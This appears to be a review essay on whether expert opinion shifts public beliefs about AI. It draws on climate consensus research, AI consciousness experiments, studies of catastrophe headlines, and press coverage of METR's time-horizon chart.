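One trusted expert can persuade someone who has no idea what other experts think, so believing that experts agree isn't always necessary. It matters when people hear experts contradict each other, as they often do on AI.

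Experiments usually show the expert's view to everyone in one group and to nobody in another, so they don't test whether the public would hear it. If the view moves the people who see it by 10 points on average, but only a tenth of the public ever sees it, average opinion across the whole public moves by 1 point.

### Whether expert views reach people

Many people can be unaware that experts agree, even when the agreement is nearly unanimous. At least 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change, but only 12% of Americans estimated the agreement at 90% or higher in a 2014 survey cited in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015).

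AI experts' warnings have had plenty of publicity. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked at what people searched for online afterwards. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

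Search counts are a poor measure of what people have heard, since someone who has read about a warning has no need to look it up. Trippenbach and colleagues also want more public pressure for AI regulation, and argue that campaigners should talk about something other than extinction. But their data suggest that the experts' statement made few people curious enough to find out more.

People who have heard something about expert opinion may have a mistaken impression of it. When Dreksler and colleagues asked the public to guess when AI researchers expect conscious AI, people tended to guess dates that were too early.

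### The gateway belief model

The best-developed theory of how expert agreement affects the public is the gateway belief model, which van der Linden and colleagues proposed for climate change. In this model, a consensus message tells people what share of experts agree on a point, which raises their own estimate of that share. The message works only through this estimate, the "gateway" belief. A higher estimate changes what people believe and how much they worry, and those changes increase their support for action.

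People have good reason to rely on expert opinion, because few have the time to study climate physics and what most specialists think is a decent guide to the answer. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* cites research in which people preferred the combined judgement of several experts.

Van der Linden and colleagues tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Everyone estimated the share of scientists who agree and answered questions about climate change at the start and again at the end. In between, most of them saw the 97% figure in one of several forms, such as a sentence or a pie chart, while a control group did not. The message raised people's estimate of the share by 12.8 points. The researchers used the changes in people's answers to estimate how strongly each belief affects the next. Multiplying these estimates along the chain gives the following effects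 on scales from 0 to 100.

| Belief | Effect of the message, in points |
|---|---|
| Scientists agree | 12.8 |
| Climate change is happening | 12.8 × 0.12 = 1.54 |
| Humans are causing it | 12.8 × 0.15 = 1.92 |
| Worry | 12.8 × 0.07 + 1.54 × 0.07 + 1.92 × 0.13 = 1.25 |
| Support for action | 1.54 × 0.08 + 1.92 × 0.08 + 1.25 × 0.19 = 0.51 |

The message changed people's view of the experts a good deal, but by this calculation it raised public support for action by only half a point out of 100.

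Critics of consensus messages, including the legal scholar Dan Kahan, have made two main objections. The first is that public understanding of the consensus hardly changed in a decade of campaigns. The second is that people accept or reject scientific claims to fit their political loyalties, so the message could backfire among those who most need persuading. Van der Linden and colleagues found no backfiring, and Republicans moved more than Democrats, though perhaps partly because they had more room to move. The researchers reply to the first objection that past campaigns reached too few people and competed with a lot of misinformation. That is plausible, but it also means, as they accept, that the effect could be much smaller outside the laboratory.

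The causal interpretation of the model has another weakness, because the experiment randomized only who saw the message. People who read carefully or wanted to please the researchers may have raised their estimate of expert agreement and their other answers together, which would make one belief look like the cause of the next. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the message changes what people think experts believe, but weaker evidence for the later steps in the model.

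*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* found that, among more than 10,000 participants, consensus messages corrected many mistaken estimates of expert agreement and slightly changed people's beliefs and worry about climate change, but had no direct effect on support for public action. The messages worked best on people who hadn't heard them before, including those on the political right and those with less trust in climate scientists. This is evidence against the concern that such messages backfire.

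### What agreement tells people about the experts

A consensus message also gives people information about the experts themselves. If 97% of a profession agrees, its members may have found the right answer or may share the same bias. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, asked Americans to imagine surveys in which 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. At each level, people rated their own belief and the scientists' skill and bias.

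Among the 847 people who received no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement among scientists raised belief by 0.24 points on average, so going from 50% to 97% would add about 11 points. Higher agreement also led people to rate the scientists who agreed as both more skilled and more biased. These changed views of the scientists accounted for 45% of the total effect on belief in this experiment, but 40% and 9% in two others, so their importance is uncertain.

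About a quarter of people (26%) believed less in human-caused climate change as expert agreement rose. Some of them may have suspected collusion. Belief fell for 54% of people when agreement went from 97% to 99%, but that is close to what we would expect if the two extra points made no difference and people moved the slider a little at random.

Walter and colleagues found that the public views AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, so suspicion could be a bigger problem for AI experts. People who distrust AI experts may take agreement among them as a sign that they all work, or hope to work, for the same few companies. This distrust might also be hard to reduce. Orchinik and colleagues had some participants read about the long history of climate science, which raised belief by 2.4 points. Others read about how scientific institutions limit bias, but this did little to reduce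 the bias they perceived. If the same holds for AI, it will be easier to convince people of AI experts' skill than of their impartiality.

Experts also have no consensus on many questions about AI's capabilities. In Pew's survey of AI experts, 51% thought that AI would drive people better than professional drivers. Honestly telling the public that experts are split seems unlikely to change anyone's mind. News coverage can hide agreement where it exists. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* cites evidence that people see less agreement among scientists after reading reports that give sceptics more space than their numbers justify.

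### Consensus messages about AI

Experiments on AI have mostly measured people's support for AI, their fear of it or their views on whether it has feelings. There seem to be no experiments in which members of the public see an expert forecast, or a disagreement between experts, and then judge what AI can do. Field's survey came close, but its participants were AI experts. Applying each of the other results to beliefs about what AI can do requires a further inference, and some of these inferences are weak.

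*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (*Science Communication*, 2026) applied the gateway belief model to AI in two preregistered experiments. Consensus messages led people to see more agreement among scientists, which made their beliefs about AI more favourable and gave them more hope. Through these changes, the messages raised support for AI research and willingness to tell others about it. Beliefs mattered more among people who doubted that scientists can work together effectively, and hope mattered more among those who thought they can.

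An indirect effect like this doesn't by itself show that people who saw the message ended up more supportive than those who didn't. Suppose the message raises perceived agreement by 10 points and each of those points adds 0.1 points of support, for an indirect effect of 1 point. If the message also irritates some readers enough to lower average support by 1 point, the total effect is zero, even though the indirect effect is still 1 point. As with climate change, estimates of the later links in the chain also rest on correlations between people's answers.

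Support for AI research doesn't reliably show what people think AI can do, because people may support it either because AI is already impressive or because it isn't good enough yet. The favourable beliefs are more relevant if they include the belief that AI can solve a problem, but people can also view AI more favourably because they consider it safer or better intentioned. These experiments are therefore decent evidence for the second premise but only weak evidence for the fourth.

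### What experts think about AI's feelings

Ladak and Caviola tested whether expert opinion affects beliefs about AI consciousness, which most people start out very sceptical about. In the five experiments reported in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, a total of 3,455 participants imagined meeting future AI systems that looked and behaved just like humans. They thought such a system was more conscious if experts said it was conscious, but they still rated the most advanced systems about as conscious as an ant on average, and far less conscious than a chimpanzee.

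*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes one scenario, set in 2200, in which the participant spends an hour on a video call with a new colleague, Emma, who is warm and friendly. The participant then learns that Emma is an AI and that experts unanimously agree she has real feelings. Even after reading this, 70% of participants thought an ant had more feelings than Emma.

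The size of the experts' effect is less clear. Caviola's article says that people gave slightly higher ratings when they heard that experts considered the AI sentient, but it gives their average as 8.60 out of 100, compared with 13.83 for people who heard no expert opinion. The article has probably swapped the two numbers, since the original paper also says that ratings rose. If so, the experts' endorsement added about 5 points, which is small on a 100-point scale but large relative to the average of 8.60 without it.

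Many people may have resisted the experts' view because they had already ruled out AI having feelings. In the same research, 44% said that it never can. Someone who is sure of that will think the experts are confused, even if they all agree.

People probably have fewer objections of this kind to claims about capability. Hardly anyone believes on principle that a machine can't write a working program. Capability is also easier to check, because people can watch an AI do a job but can't watch it feel something. So experts may persuade people more easily about capability, but people also need experts less once they can see the results for themselves. Ladak and Caviola's results don't show which of these matters more.

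### Who says it and what they say

An expert might persuade people because she is an expert or because of the facts she mentions. To separate the two, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) gave 2,142 Americans either one of four short texts or no text. Two texts said that AI could cut emissions from buildings and reduce their energy use by about 8% by 2050, even without new policies. The other two said that AI could use as much electricity as a whole country. In each pair, one text cited a scientific source and the other cited the news for the same figures.

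People then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Those who read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The texts changed that average as follows.

| Content of the text | Source: scientist | Source: news |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a lot of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content made a large difference. The source had almost no effect and clearly mattered for only one of the many outcomes, people's interest in an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, one such result could easily arise by chance.

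The experiment shows that scientists had no advantage over journalists when both cited the same evidence, but who is speaking may still matter in other circumstances. Both versions gave exact figures and linked to a respectable source, and some readers probably assumed that the journalist had got the figures from scientists. No group read the same claims without a source, or from a company that sells AI. In ordinary life, experts often give opinions without figures, which leaves people with little except the expert's reputation to judge by.

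When asked what the text said about AI's impact, readers placed the positive texts above +70 and the negative ones below −70, so their own views moved at most about a third of the way towards the text, or slightly more for the negative ones. People gave advice a similar weight in the experiments by Logg and colleagues. All four texts also made readers feel less well informed, by about 4 to 5 points out of 100.

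This experiment comes closer than the others to testing beliefs about capability, since whether AI can cut a building's energy use is a question about what AI can do. People also seemed to generalise. The texts about buildings made them more willing to pay for a chatbot, by 8 points on a 200-point scale, and the texts about electricity use lowered their view of AI's impact on humanity by 10.5 points. However, most people probably had no firm opinion about AI and the environment beforehand, which made them easier to persuade. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has much firmer ideas about what it can do. The researchers also measured views only just after people read the texts, so the effect may not have lasted.

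### Warnings of catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, asked about what they called capability. In three experiments in 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw either no headlines or five headlines, with short introductions, about one of three subjects: existential threats from AI, harms it is already causing, or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in the subject they read about.

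Headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. These effects are about 6% to 7% of the scale's range. In the third experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also used a scale from 1 to 10 and found an effect of 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range. That result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the many hypotheses they tested. The study's main question was whether the headlines made people care less about AI's present harms, and they did not consistently do so.

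The capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. A person who thinks that AI could cause a disaster but never will has no good way to answer this. Hoes and Gilardi realised that the question might mix up likelihood and impact, and added separate questions about each in the later experiments. The capability question also covers only the capability to do great harm. Someone who reads about terrorists using AI might come to think AI is more dangerous without thinking it is any better at medicine or programming.

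The experiments also varied the subject of the headlines but not the speaker. So if a headline mentioned a famous scientist, nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the scientist and how much from the frightening subject.

People can believe a warning without acting on it. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children did best. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's findings, because campaigners wanted to know what would move people to act, whereas the headline experiments measured what people believed.

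### Own use, friends and the news

Expert opinion on AI competes with people's own experience, because anyone can form a view by using a chatbot for ten minutes. Climate scientists don't face this competition, since nobody can check the world's climate that way. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found in a large survey of US adults that concern about AI was associated with both people's experience of using a model such as ChatGPT and their general trust in science. The survey can't show which influence is stronger, or whether either one causes the concern.

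Using AI seems to move people away from expert opinion on whether it is conscious. Most experts deny that current AI is conscious, but two thirds of people in a study by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming thought that tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness, according to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024). Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that the more people used such tools, the more consciousness they saw in them. Using the tools may have persuaded them, or people who readily see minds in machines may enjoy chatting with the tools more.

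An experiment by Allen and Caviola, described in Caviola's article, gives better evidence that use has an effect. Participants played a game in which they could earn more money by "harming" GPT-4, which had been told to act as if it could feel pain. When they harmed it, it described its suffering at length and begged them to stop. Over the game, their average rating of its capacity to suffer rose by 5.6 points, from 9.5 to 15.1 out of 100. Expert endorsement probably added about the same amount, 5 points, in Ladak and Caviola's research. The scenarios and questions were too different for a proper comparison, but neither came close to convincing most people.

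Whether experts or personal experience has more influence on what people believe AI can do probably depends on the task. A person who asks a chatbot about her home town and gets three wrong answers doesn't need an expert to know that it makes mistakes. But she can't easily find out whether an agent could do a programmer's work for a day or design a protein that binds to its target, so experts should have more influence on questions like these. Her own experience may still mislead her, because it seems natural to conclude that a chatbot that gets the mayor's name wrong can't do advanced mathematics.

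Friends may influence people's beliefs more than experts do. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research going back to the 1940s which found that voters were influenced mainly by talking to opinion leaders in their own communities. They also quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that lots of people "believe what their friends believe". None of this research measured beliefs about AI's capabilities. Experts may also influence people indirectly, as when a friend repeats something an expert said on a podcast. Experiments in which each person reads a text alone don't capture this, so they could understate the influence of experts as well as overstate it.

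The news reaches more people than any of these other influences, and the search data suggest that a vivid story can arouse more interest than a statement by famous scientists. Most people also hear experts' views through the news, and the coverage may differ from what the experts said.

### METR's chart in the press

METR's chart of time horizons is a good test of how an expert measurement reaches the public, because the coverage can be compared with METR's own version. In the title of its 20 November 2026 update, METR said that the relevant capabilities "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". MIT Technology Review covered the update the same day, and Newsroom America published two summaries of that article. It headlined one by saying that AI's gains continue on verifiable tasks but lag on judgement, and the other, *Media Monitor* (2026), by saying that models lag on judgement-heavy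 tasks despite rapid gains.

The two headlines report the same facts in opposite order, so people who read only the first few words will get opposite impressions from them. Neither mentions that capabilities are getting harder to measure, which was half of METR's title.

The summaries are fairly careful. They raise the question of how far progress on tasks a program can check carries over to other work. They include a second opinion from Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and thought much more work was needed. One summary adds that people had often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures are complicated.

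Some details still changed. According to both summaries, the original chart showed that the length of tasks that models "could successfully complete" doubled every four months. The time horizon is the task length at which models fail half the time, but a reader would naturally take the quoted phrase to mean tasks that models complete reliably. Four months also seems to be the doubling time of the more recent trend, which is faster than METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025 as a whole.

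The summaries also describe AI as possibly doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. But METR attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so the effect of AI alone would be closer to a factor of 1.8. None of these changes is very large, but two of the three make AI sound more capable or more influential than METR did.

Enthusiasts changed the message much more. *The scariest chart in AI*, a Natural20 newsletter, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 14.5 hours and called this nearly two days of expert labour "replaced in a single AI session". At a 50% success rate, an employer who handed over such tasks would get a failure about half the time, and would still need an expert to identify the failures. The newsletter also made the result sound more impressive by pointing out that the confidence interval stretched up to 98 hours, which is more than two working weeks. An interval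 that wide mainly shows that METR's estimate was imprecise.

The newsletter's forecast also doesn't follow from its own numbers. It put the doubling time at around four months and said that agents could handle tasks that take several weeks by the middle of 2026. Starting from 14.5 hours in February, one doubling gives 29 hours in June, less than one 40-hour week. Reaching two working weeks would take about two and a half doublings, or until around the end of the year.

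Even a warning about misreading the chart may have changed as people passed it on. In February 2026, MIT Technology Review published an article explaining what the chart measures and how people misunderstand it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) praised the article as "particularly nuanced". The newsletter Natural20 told its readers that MIT Technology Review had called the chart "misleading". If Natural20 meant the same article, it turned a criticism of the chart's readers into a criticism of METR.

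Sceptics also simplify. Naam calls the most important charts in AI wrong in the title of an essay, but mostly criticises what people have inferred from METR's measurements, along with forecasts such as the *AI 2027* scenario, which implied time horizons more than 100 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google. A reader who remembers only the title may dismiss a sound measurement because other people inferred too much from it.

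Better charts would help only if the press used them. Fithian recommends publishing time horizons with diagnostic plots that show how well the time a task takes humans predicts how difficult it is for AI. Researchers would find these plots useful, but a newsletter that left out the 50% success rate is unlikely to print them.

The different versions of METR's result would make a good experiment on the fourth premise. Researchers could randomly assign people to read METR's own summary, an enthusiastic newsletter, a sceptical essay, two experts who disagree about the chart, or nothing. They could then ask participants how often they think the best AI agents would complete a software task that takes a skilled person eight hours. This question is only about capability, and researchers could compare the answers with METR's test results. The experiment would show whether hearing from experts changes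 people's beliefs and whether it makes them more accurate. Asking again a month later would show whether any change lasted.
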